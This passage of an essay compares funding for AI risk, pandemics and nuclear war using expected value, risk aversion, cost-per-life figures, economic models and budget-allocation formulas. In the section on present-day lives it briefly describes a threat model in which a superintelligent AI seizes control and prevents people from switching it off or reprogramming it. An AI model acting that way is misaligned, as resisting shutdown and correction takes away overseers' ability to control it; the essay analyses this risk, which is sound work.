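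A donor may be unable to say whether the chance that the programme will backfire is 30%, 60% or something in between. Greaves explores the idea that such a donor should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under one rule Greaves considers, an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every probability in the set. In the example, funding the programme has higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of backfiring is 30%, but lower if it is 60%, so both choices are permissible and the donor can't use expected value to decide between them.

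Greaves and MacAskill doubt that reasonable uncertainty goes this far. They calculate that for AI work to save as few as 0.001 lives per $100, there would have to be only 10^14 future lives, an AI risk of only 0.001%, and a programme that removed only 0.001% of that risk. They think it unreasonable to believe all three, though they accept that others disagree. But all their figures assume that the work lowers the risk at least slightly, so they don't cover the possibility that the work raises it.

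There may also be important consequences that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they had no idea how much good science would do. They answer that we can include a catch-all category for everything we haven't thought of, and that a choice can be rational given what we know now even if later discoveries would change it.

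DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this problem is too serious for ordinary expected value to handle, because people cannot list many of the futures that matter and have no good reason to trust that their intuitions account for the missing ones. He replaces expected value with an imprecise version that includes unawareness, and argues that it does not let us say which of two strategies is better.

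Critics made several replies in 2025 and 2026. One is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel, as they do when someone helps the old lady. Defenders answer that they would have to cancel exactly, and that discovering one new effect usually changes what we should expect of the others. Another reply is that a donor might as well follow her best guess, because if the argument is right then nothing else is better. This is persuasive only if she has no other reasons to choose. If she also values honesty or kindness to people around her, those values can still guide her when the sum of all consequences cannot.

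DiGiovanni's argument applies to bednets and asteroids as well as AI, if we judge work on them by all its consequences. It leaves the three causes unranked rather than reversing their order. Still, it is easier to believe that people have overlooked something decisive about AI, which is changing every few months, than about asteroid orbits.

### Risk aversion

Even a donor with precise probabilities may not want to maximise expected value. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates three kinds of risk aversion. A person may especially want to avoid the worst states of the world, to avoid making no difference or doing harm, or to avoid acting on uncertain probabilities.

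The invented example below shows how much this can matter. The third column gives the expected value. The fourth uses a simple rule for someone averse to making no difference. The rule starts from the worst result and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The last column leaves out any outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000.

| Use of the same budget | Possible results | Expected lives saved | Squared-chance rule | Ignoring small chances |
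|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | Saves 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic work | 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10 million | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| AI work | 2 in 100,000 chance of saving 5 billion; 1 in 100,000 chance of costing 5 billion | 50,000 | −100,000 | 0 |

AI work comes first on expected value and last on both of the other rules. Its score of −100,000 comes almost entirely from the chance of backfiring. Without that chance, AI work would score 2 on the squared-chance rule, which is still last but no longer worse than doing nothing. Global health comes first on the squared-chance rule, and pandemic work comes first if one ignores small chances.

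Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern with more detailed models. It compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with two existential-risk projects whose effects would last for 10,000 to 100,000 years. The safer project was more likely to work, while the riskier one had a higher expected value but a greater chance of backfiring. Without risk aversion, the riskier project was thousands of times as cost-effective as bednets. With moderate aversion to making no difference, both existential-risk projects were worse than doing nothing. Strong aversion to uncertain probabilities ruled out the riskier project but left the safer one well ahead of bednets. Rethink Priorities does not say which causes the projects represent, and many of its inputs are guesses. Much AI work seems closer to the riskier project, and stockpiling protective equipment to the safer one.

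In the same models, by contrast, aversion to the worst states of the world left both existential-risk projects ahead of bednets, because it gives extra weight to a world in which the catastrophe happens. Greaves and MacAskill think this is the better attitude for an altruist, who should care about how the world turns out and not about whether her own gift was wasted. They apply the same reasoning to uncertain probabilities. Nobody knows how large the risk of extinction is, and preparing for pandemics doesn't make that any more uncertain. This argument is convincing for pandemic preparation, but less so for AI work that might speed up the technology. When Rethink Priorities combined aversion to the worst outcomes with strong aversion to uncertain probabilities, the riskier project again became worse than doing nothing.

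Dislike of long shots therefore counts against all work on existential risk, though on Greaves and MacAskill's inputs it counts less against work on AI than against work on pandemics or asteroids. The danger of backfiring counts more against work on AI than against the other two. Donors can reduce that danger, for example by choosing projects that give AI developers little commercial help, but a $100 gift is unlikely to succeed whichever project they choose.

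## The case for reducing AI risk that counts only people alive today

Doubts about tiny probabilities matter most to people whose case for AI work depends on a vast future, and less to those who worry that AI might kill people now alive. To show how soon that could happen, Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander also thought caring about the far future rarely changes what people should do, since most pandemic and nuclear projects aim to prevent disasters within the next 10 to 30 years.

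Yudkowsky and Soares take the most extreme position. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, and they want governments to stop its development. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), explains one of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons. Developers would have to solve alignment on the first critical try, because a superintelligent system that had taken control would prevent anyone from switching it off or reprogramming it. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need a calculation to put AI first, but people who estimate the risk at 1% or 10% need to compare reducing it with other uses of the same money, such as saving people from malaria.

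### The price of a percentage point

With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000 (Greaves and MacAskill assumed $4,000). Saving 80 million people at $5,000 each would cost $400 billion, so work that lowers extinction risk by one point for less than that saves lives more cheaply than those charities do, even if future people count for nothing.

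Whether AI work is that cheap depends on the size of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. The table applies that assumption to different levels of risk, on the further assumption that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone now alive.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Present lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
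| 0.25% | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | $3,300 |
| 10% (Ord) | 8 million | $125 |

Work to reduce AI risk is as cost-effective as distributing bednets if the risk is 0.25%. The superforecasters' median estimate is just above that, but the estimate from those with the best reciprocal scores is well below it, at 0.088%. The comparison depends just as much on the assumption that spending $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk.

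Governments use a very different price for saving a life. The value of a statistical life is the total amount people will pay for small cuts in risk that together save one life on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $11.8 million. That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. One percentage point of extinction risk means 3.3 million expected American deaths. At $11.8 million each, avoiding them is worth about $39 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year.

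That is nearly a hundred times the donor's $400 billion, although it counts only about 4% of the world's people. The gap arises because the $11.8 million measures what saving a life is worth to the people at risk, whereas the $5,000 is the cost of saving a life somewhere else. Greaves and MacAskill considered a $250 billion pandemic programme. If the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics is 3% and the programme removes a hundredth of that risk, each life saved costs about $104,000, so a donor should buy bednets instead. But if the United States paid the full cost and counted only Americans, each life saved would cost it about $2.5 million, well below its usual standard of $11.8 million.

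### Problems with the donor's calculation

Effective altruists have debated such calculations on their online forum since Alexander's post. One objection is that returns diminish. Perhaps the first $10 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, at $125 per life saved, while the next point would cost $100 billion, at $1,250 per life. A donor today adds to whatever others will spend over the coming decades, which could be tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. If the last of that money does a hundredth as much good as the first, AI work costs $12,500 per life saved instead of $125, which is more than bednets cost.

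The case is also weaker if the catastrophe comes late, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by then. Someone who is 40 today is unlikely to be alive in 2100, so preventing extinction in that year would mostly save people who don't yet exist. If half of today's population had died by then, cutting the risk by one percentage point would prevent only 40 million expected deaths among people alive today, and the break-even price would fall to $200 billion. The survivors would also have fewer years left than the young children whom bednets mostly save. This matters less to people who expect dangerous AI within ten years.

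Some of the low costs per life cited in the debate were not measured. One comparison put the cost of saving a life through work on existential risk at $125 to $1,250, based on a proposal that funders should be willing to pay between $100 million and $1 billion to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. A willingness to pay $125 per life does not show that anyone can save lives at that price, and the proposal may already have given weight to future generations. The evidence for bednets is stronger, because researchers have measured their effects in trials.

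### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the government's method to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

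They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At the lowest official value, $7 million per life, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate US agencies use, reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test without counting future generations. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

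The reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. If we count only the benefits to Americans alive today, the package would break even at about one in 1,300.

Most of the money would go to pandemic defence, for which the evidence is better. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Lowering their annual probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because it has no comparable record of disasters.

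However, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, so they have to achieve much less. On the same cautious assumptions about discounting and the value of a life, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 117,000. Even on the superforecasters' estimate, spread evenly over the decades to 2100, this reduction is about 2% of the next decade's AI risk. A government can therefore be quite sceptical about AI risk and still have good reason to fund safety work.

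### Economic models of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per head. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the spending reduced the risk enough. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

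The best amount to spend depends on how well the spending works. According to the investor's newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, if safety measures halve the risk Jones assumes, the optimum is 8.3% of GDP a year. If they remove only a fifth of it, the optimum is 5.9%. Valuing later generations raises the optimum to 29.5%. Even an enormous future can raise the budget only so far, because spending can't exceed the whole economy and the best measures get funded first. DT Next reports that Jones first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, and he told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

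Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth. They assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year while people remain in charge. If a well-aligned AI takes over and slow human decisions no longer hold the economy back, growth could reach 30%. Extinction has a value of zero. The planner counts future generations too, but discounts welfare by 3% a year in the main case, which leaves only about 5% of the weight for everything after the first century. The welfare from consumption C, measured in multiples of what a person needs to survive, is

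u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

The number θ determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is 1.5, welfare can never exceed 2, however rich people become. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in the main case.

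| θ | Welfare added by each doubling of consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% more than the doubling before | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | The same | 45% |
| 1.5 | 29% less | 0.28% |
| 2 | 50% less | 0.001% |

Raising θ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. But they warn that how individuals spread their spending over time may not show how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Because the limit depends so heavily on θ, the 0.28% figure is better evidence that the choice of θ matters than that the limit is correct.

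Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on safety research. But the planner makes these payments after the takeover, out of an economy growing by 30% a year, fast enough to make up a loss of seven-eighths in about seven years. People today don't have that income, and the payment buys complete safety, which no research programme can guarantee. Jones's 1% of GDP is a more useful guide to current budgets.

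*‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum essay that extends an earlier model by Jones, finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner allow for such growth, but their main calculations leave out the possibility that AI would prevent deaths from other causes. They accept that including it would strengthen the case for taking the risk.

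### Catastrophes with survivors

Counting future people changes the ranking of risks when a catastrophe would kill billions but probably not everyone, as in Parfit's comparison of the two wars. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%. On his figures, about one such war in 50 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

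Suppose one project lowers the chance of nuclear war by two percentage points and another lowers the chance of extinction from AI by one point. If the war would kill five billion people, the nuclear project saves 100 million lives in expectation and the AI project saves 80 million. Anyone who counts only those deaths should fund the nuclear project. But if the nuclear project lowers existential risk by only 0.04 points, someone who cares mainly about the far future should consider the AI project 25 times as valuable.

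Ord's estimates still put AI first for people who count only present lives, if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, compared with 250 million for nuclear war. AI's lead over nuclear war shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 3, and it would shrink further if some takeovers left people alive. On the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war ranks above AI as a cause of mass death.

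Shulman and Thornley therefore expect a longtermist government with a fixed budget to move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. They add that a nuclear war could leave the survivors more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes, so preventing nuclear war is more valuable for the long run than one would conclude from the 0.1% alone.

Refuges are even harder to justify by counting only people alive today. A well-stocked bunker would save only a tiny share of them, though its occupants might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call such projects pure longtermist goods and think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, that would fund $1.65 billion of annual spending.

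### Delay

Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years, but nobody now alive can wait that long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers timing from the point of view of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today will eventually die anyway, and superintelligence might cure disease and slow ageing, so he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

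A much simpler calculation than his shows why. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about as many expected deaths as adding 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. People alive today should then accept a delay of at most about 16 months for each percentage point by which it lowers the risk. If superintelligence would prevent only half the deaths, they should accept up to about 32 months.

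Bostrom's models also include the pace of safety research, the better quality of life that AI might bring, and the possibility that each extra year of life may be worth less than the last. Giving more weight to people who are worse off favours moving even faster. In many versions of the models, the best plan is to develop AI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

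The contrast with his earlier view is large, but the figure of ten million years exaggerates it, because waiting also exposes people to other existential risks. On Ord's estimates, a longtermist would accept a ten-year pause if it lowered AI risk by about 0.7 percentage points. For people alive today, the reduction would have to be about 7.5 points to make up for the deaths during those years. A pause that cut AI risk from 10% to 7% would therefore be worthwhile to a longtermist but not to people who count only their own generation.

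MacAskill anticipated this division in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He worried that people who came to care about AI without caring about future generations might notice how much they could gain from it, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and want AI sooner. He considered any agreement between the two groups about what to do "a very fragile state of affairs".

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version he posted for discussion, Bostrom says that he left out the question of how to minimise existential risk and that other important factors would affect the best timeline, so he doesn't present the result as a final verdict on timing. A reader objected that people also want happy lives for their children and don't want the world to end. According to a reply in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, concern for one's children does favour a later date, but concern for one's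 parents favours an earlier one.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's case for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as for future generations, because he is 58 and thinks AI could kill him before he is 65. How much a person stands to gain from faster AI depends on their age, their health and how likely they think a catastrophe is. An 85-year-old may have no other hope of a much longer life, while a 20-year-old can wait a decade for safer systems and probably still benefit.

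Häggström counted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as another advocate of speed. But in September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Such a slowdown could be justified whether we count only people alive today or future generations as well. On the simple calculation above, a one-year delay benefits existing people if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for someone who puts the total risk at 10% and expects the year to be spent on testing and repair.

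The open-ended halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want is harder to justify to people alive today, because many of them would die before it ended. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill them, a halt makes sense for them, since they would do better to live out their normal lives. But at a 10% risk, a short pause would serve them better than a halt lasting decades.

### Governments, voters and donors

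Governments have similar reasons to spend on safety whether or not they count future people, because they spend so little now that they haven't funded many of the measures both approaches recommend. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much as one based on strong longtermism. Once a government has funded the best measures, the remaining ones reduce risk by less.

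Shulman and Thornley illustrate these diminishing returns with an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points. The example explains why returns fall, but it doesn't show that they fall fast enough to make the two policies nearly equal. Shulman and Thornley support that claim mainly with their own judgement about which measures work best.

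A government that followed strong longtermism without limit could also demand far more than its citizens would accept. Shulman and Thornley mention higher taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and isolated, self-sufficient colonies. A democracy could not sustain such a policy, so they want longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics and to persuade citizens to care more about the future.

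Most voters have a personal reason to support the cheaper programme. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, it would protect them from one of the larger risks to their lives, whatever they think about people in the distant future. But each voter gains little from campaigning for it, and cost-benefit arguments rarely motivate people. Voters may also disagree about delay, since elderly or seriously ill people have more to lose from waiting for a cure.

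Donors who compare AI safety with global health are more likely to find that their choice depends on whether they count future people. Suppose the next $1 billion for AI safety would lower extinction risk by 1 in 100,000. It would save 80,000 present lives at $12,500 each, so a donor who counts only those lives should choose bednets, which save a life for $5,000. AI safety would match bednets if the donor also counted 12 billion future people, about as many as will be born in the next ninety years at today's rate, so ordinary concern for children and grandchildren could be enough to close the gap. If diminishing returns made the same $1 billion a hundred times less effective, the donor would have to count about two trillion people, and the choice would depend on whether humanity has a very long future.

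## How to divide resources between risks

A donor or government that decides to spend on existential risk has to divide the money between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. The standard rule in economics is to keep moving money to wherever an extra dollar would do more good. Under the best division, the last dollar spent on each risk does the same amount of good, and a risk gets no money if even its first dollar would do less.

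The probability of a catastrophe tells a funder how much good it would do to remove the whole risk. The value of the next dollar also depends on how hard the risk is to reduce and how much others already spend on it. Effective altruists usually estimate this value by multiplying three factors, called scale, tractability and neglectedness:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional rise in spending) × (proportional rise in spending ÷ extra dollars)

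The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose the world spends $9 billion a year on AI risk and $500 million on engineered pandemics, and that in both fields a 1% rise in spending removes 0.05% of the risk. Ord estimates that AI is three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe (10% against 3.3%). But an extra $9 million raises spending on AI by only 0.1%, which lowers the risk by 0.0005 percentage points. The same $9 million raises spending on pandemics by 1.8% and lowers that risk by 0.003 points, six times as much. Extra money should therefore go to pandemics until spending on them reaches a third of spending on AI.

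Ord therefore advises funders to work out the best division of the whole world's spending and then help bring the actual division closer to it. A small donor who follows this advice gives everything to the risk where the next dollar does the most good, rather than splitting her gift in the ideal proportions, because her gift is too small to change which risk that is.

### A budget with logarithmic returns

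Calculating the ideal shares requires an assumption about how quickly returns fall as spending rises. A common one is that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending achieves as much as the last. Cotton-Barratt calls this a law only in the loose sense that Moore's law is one, and expects it to hold in fields made up of many different problems, where people solve the cheap ones first. He points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has grown roughly linearly, while research resources have grown exponentially.

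Write p for the probability of a catastrophe, k for the tractability of the risk, x for the amount spent on it and V for the value that the catastrophe would destroy. Apart from a constant, the good done by spending x is

V × p × k × ln(x)

and the good done by the next dollar is

V × p × k ÷ x

If V is the same for every risk, the next dollar does the same amount of good whichever risk it is spent on when x is proportional to p × k. Each risk's share of the budget is then its p × k divided by the sum of p × k across all the risks.

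Ord's estimates are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. If the risks are equally tractable, dividing the budget in proportion to these estimates gives AI 74%, pandemics 25% and nuclear war 1%. The table repeats the calculation with the tournament superforecasters' extinction estimates, then with the AI experts' 3% in place of the superforecasters' figure for AI.

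| Probabilities | Tractability of AI risk | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Same as the others | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Ord | Ten times lower | 23% | 75% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | Same as the others | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | Ten times lower | 31% | 8% | 61% |
| AI experts for AI, superforecasters for the rest | Same as the others | 97% | 0.3% | 2% |
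| AI experts for AI, superforecasters for the rest | Ten times lower | 78% | 3% | 19% |

The superforecasters think AI is far less dangerous than Ord does. But if all the risks are equally tractable, their estimates give AI a larger share of resources than his do, because their estimate for engineered pandemics is lower than his by an even larger factor. If AI risk is ten times harder to reduce than the others, engineered pandemics come first on Ord's estimates and nuclear war comes first on the superforecasters', while AI still comes first on the AI experts'.

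The table leaves out the number of future lives because it is part of V, which cancels. The shares are therefore the same for a future of 10^14 lives as for one of 10^45. *Total existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that comparing risks by probability alone assumes that they are equally severe. If an AI takeover would destroy four times as much value as extinction from a virus or a nuclear war, AI's share on Ord's figures would rise from 74% to 92%.

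### How reliable the shares are

Ord proposes dividing resources in proportion to probability when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post by four participants in a critical-writing challenge, objects that he took this rule from an article that only conjectures it. The calculation above proves the rule for logarithmic returns. If returns grew with the square root of spending, the ideal shares would be proportional to the square of p × k. On Ord's figures, AI would then get 90%, pandemics 10% and nuclear war almost nothing. If returns diminished faster than logarithmically, so that doubling the spending on a risk cut the value of the next dollar to a quarter, AI would get 60%, pandemics 34% and nuclear war 6%.

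Cotton-Barratt cites a study of scientific fields that found roughly logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones. The study measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors. Research on AI risk is young, so AI may deserve more resources than the logarithmic formula suggests. But neither pattern fits a project that achieves nothing until it is large. When Covid-19 appeared, raising the budget for a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have helped, because nobody could have supplied the world for $2 million.

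The critique's main complaint is that Ord spends much of his book estimating probabilities and almost none estimating tractability. It suggests that AI risk may be harder to reduce than pandemic risk, because nobody can describe precisely how an AI catastrophe would unfold, whereas scientists understand pandemics fairly well and the remaining problems are mostly engineering and policy. This is a reason to doubt that the two risks are equally tractable, but we can be unsure how to solve a problem without knowing that it is hard. If AI risk were equally likely to be ten times more or ten times less tractable than pandemic risk, its average tractability would be about five times that of pandemic risk. Giving AI a smaller share of resources would require evidence that work on it is likely to fail.

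The probabilities are uncertain too. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude. If his estimate for AI is three times too high and his estimate for pandemics is three times too low, the two should swap shares. So the 74% is more useful as a check on extreme allocations than as a target. A 1% share for AI, for example, would be hard to defend on any row of the table.

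### When one risk changes the value of reducing another

People have to survive every danger to reach a long future. Preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone leaves a 90% chance of a long future if the risk from AI is 10%, but only a 10% chance if that risk is 90%, so preventing the pandemic is then worth one-ninth as much in the long run. A pandemic risk of 3.3%, by comparison, lowers the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by only 3.3%.

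Someone who is very pessimistic about AI therefore has two reasons to put it first. An AI catastrophe is more likely, and success against other risks is less likely to matter. For small changes in risk, accounting for the second reason means replacing each probability p in the budget formula with the odds, p ÷ (1 − p). At 90% AI risk, this cuts the share for pandemics from 3.6% to 0.4%. But many people put the risk that high because they think alignment is extremely difficult. If AI risk is also a hundred times less tractable than the other risks, AI's share falls to about 72%, slightly below its share under Ord's figures with equal tractability.

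The nine-fold reduction applies to the long-run future. People saved from a pandemic would still live until the AI catastrophe, so a funder who cares about present lives should discount pandemic work much less, especially if AI is unlikely to become dangerous for decades.

Reducing one risk also makes it more valuable to reduce the others. Suppose a programme cuts biological risk, b, by a fraction f in every century, and the total risk from all sources is r per century. By Thorstad's calculation, the programme lengthens humanity's expected future by

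f × b ÷ (r × (r − f × b))

centuries. Halving the total risk from 20% to 10% makes the same programme about four times as valuable. Survivors can then expect a future twice as long, and the programme lengthens it by twice as large a proportion. A breakthrough in AI safety would therefore be good news for the people who work on pandemics and a reason to give them more money.

AI can also increase the other risks, by helping terrorists to design viruses or by making nuclear war more likely. Money spent on one risk may therefore do most of its good by reducing another. If better safeguards on AI models removed 1% of Ord's AI risk and 5% of his risk from engineered pandemics, they would lower the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points and the pandemic risk by about 0.17. A foundation that judged the safeguards only by their effect on AI takeover would miss more than half the benefit.

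### Order of arrival

If advanced AI arrives soon, slower hazards have less time to cause a catastrophe first. Suppose AI arrives in ten years and either destroys humanity or makes it safe from everything else. If Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics is spread evenly over the century, only about 0.33% falls in those ten years. If nuclear risk is scaled down in the same way, AI's share of the budget rises from 74% to 97%.

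That figure assumes that AI will make people safe if it doesn't destroy them. If it leaves survivors with the same biological dangers as before, the risk in the other 90 years still counts. The figure also assumes that pandemic risk is spread evenly over the years, which is doubtful because AI may make viruses easier to design long before it can protect anyone from them. If AI raised the yearly risk from engineered pandemics tenfold during those ten years, the total would return to 3.3%, and pandemics would again deserve about a quarter of the budget.

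Few people are certain when AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to arrive in ten years or after the end of the century should count a pandemic risk of about 1.8%, which leaves pandemics with a share of around 15%. This person should also prefer projects that would help within the decade, such as stockpiling masks, to ones that would take thirty years to help. Extreme climate change should be discounted more heavily than pandemics, because its worst effects would come late in the century or afterwards.

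Ord gives further reasons to deal with the earliest risks first. Later risks can wait until people understand them better and probably have more money to spend on them. He also gives priority to risks that would strike suddenly or without smaller disasters as a warning. The critique asks how to combine these considerations. One person might put AI first because it is the most likely cause of catastrophe and may come without warning, while another might put nuclear war first because it could happen tomorrow and would leave survivors more vulnerable to other dangers. Ord doesn't explain in his book how to weigh these arguments against each other.

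The budget formula can account for much of this. A risk that others will pay to reduce later is less neglected than it looks, a risk that comes without warning leaves less time to respond, and a war that makes other catastrophes more likely has a higher effective probability. Putting numbers on these effects makes it harder to count the same advantage twice, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

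### Catastrophes that cannot be assessed one at a time

Governments usually approve a project if its benefits exceed its costs. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can fail when the projects are large compared with the economy. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. Welfare is

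−(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ consumption later)

so numbers closer to zero are better, and a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40% of consumption to prevent either of two identical catastrophes, so preventing each one passes the usual cost-benefit test if it costs 35%. But after paying to prevent one, they are poorer today and less threatened later, so preventing the second is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption. It is therefore best to prevent exactly one.

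Starting with the best project and adding others while they help can also lead a government to the wrong plan. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. Preventing the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while preventing each of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. The first is the best choice if people can prevent only one, yet the best plan is to prevent the other two and accept the first. Ranking single projects would not reveal that plan, so the government has to compare combinations of projects.

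Martin and Pindyck use what they call rough numbers to apply the method to seven dangers, which include a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism and climate catastrophe, but not AI. Which dangers are worth preventing depends on how sharply welfare falls as people become poorer. With the welfare formula from the example, people should prevent five of the seven and leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If welfare falls much more sharply, they should add climate catastrophe and drop bioterrorism and storms. Preventing the virus is worthwhile in both cases.

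The result matters only for policies with large costs, such as spending 8% of GDP on AI safety, as one version of Jones's model recommends, or giving up decades of growth by halting AI. A country that did either would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on pandemics. But a $10 billion programme is about 0.01% of the world economy, so a donor or government can safely judge it on its own.

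Most of the catastrophes in the 2015 paper make survivors poorer. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) adds pandemics that kill part of the population without making survivors poorer, and finds that the projects still affect each other's value. People would give up more than 10% of consumption to avoid future pandemics, partly because they also face the risk of economic disaster.

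Preventing one cause of extinction makes it more valuable to prevent another, because people benefit from avoiding the second only if they survive the first. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of survival is 25% if people prevent neither, 50% if they prevent one and 100% if they prevent both, so preventing the second danger adds twice as much as preventing the first. Paying for one expensive project does leave less money for the next, but this effect is tiny at today's levels of spending. Funders therefore have little reason to treat work on AI and work on pandemics as rivals, except when the two compete for the same grants.

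### Concentrating on AI or spreading the money

A funder who puts everything into AI risk has to believe that even the last dollar of the grant will do more good there than anywhere else. Even if AI is the most probable cause of catastrophe, the money may do more good elsewhere if others already spend heavily on AI risk. The belief is easier to justify for a small donor. If returns are logarithmic, a gift of $1 million to a field that spends $1 billion lowers the value of the next dollar there by only 0.1%, so a donor who wants to maximise expected value has no reason to split the gift.

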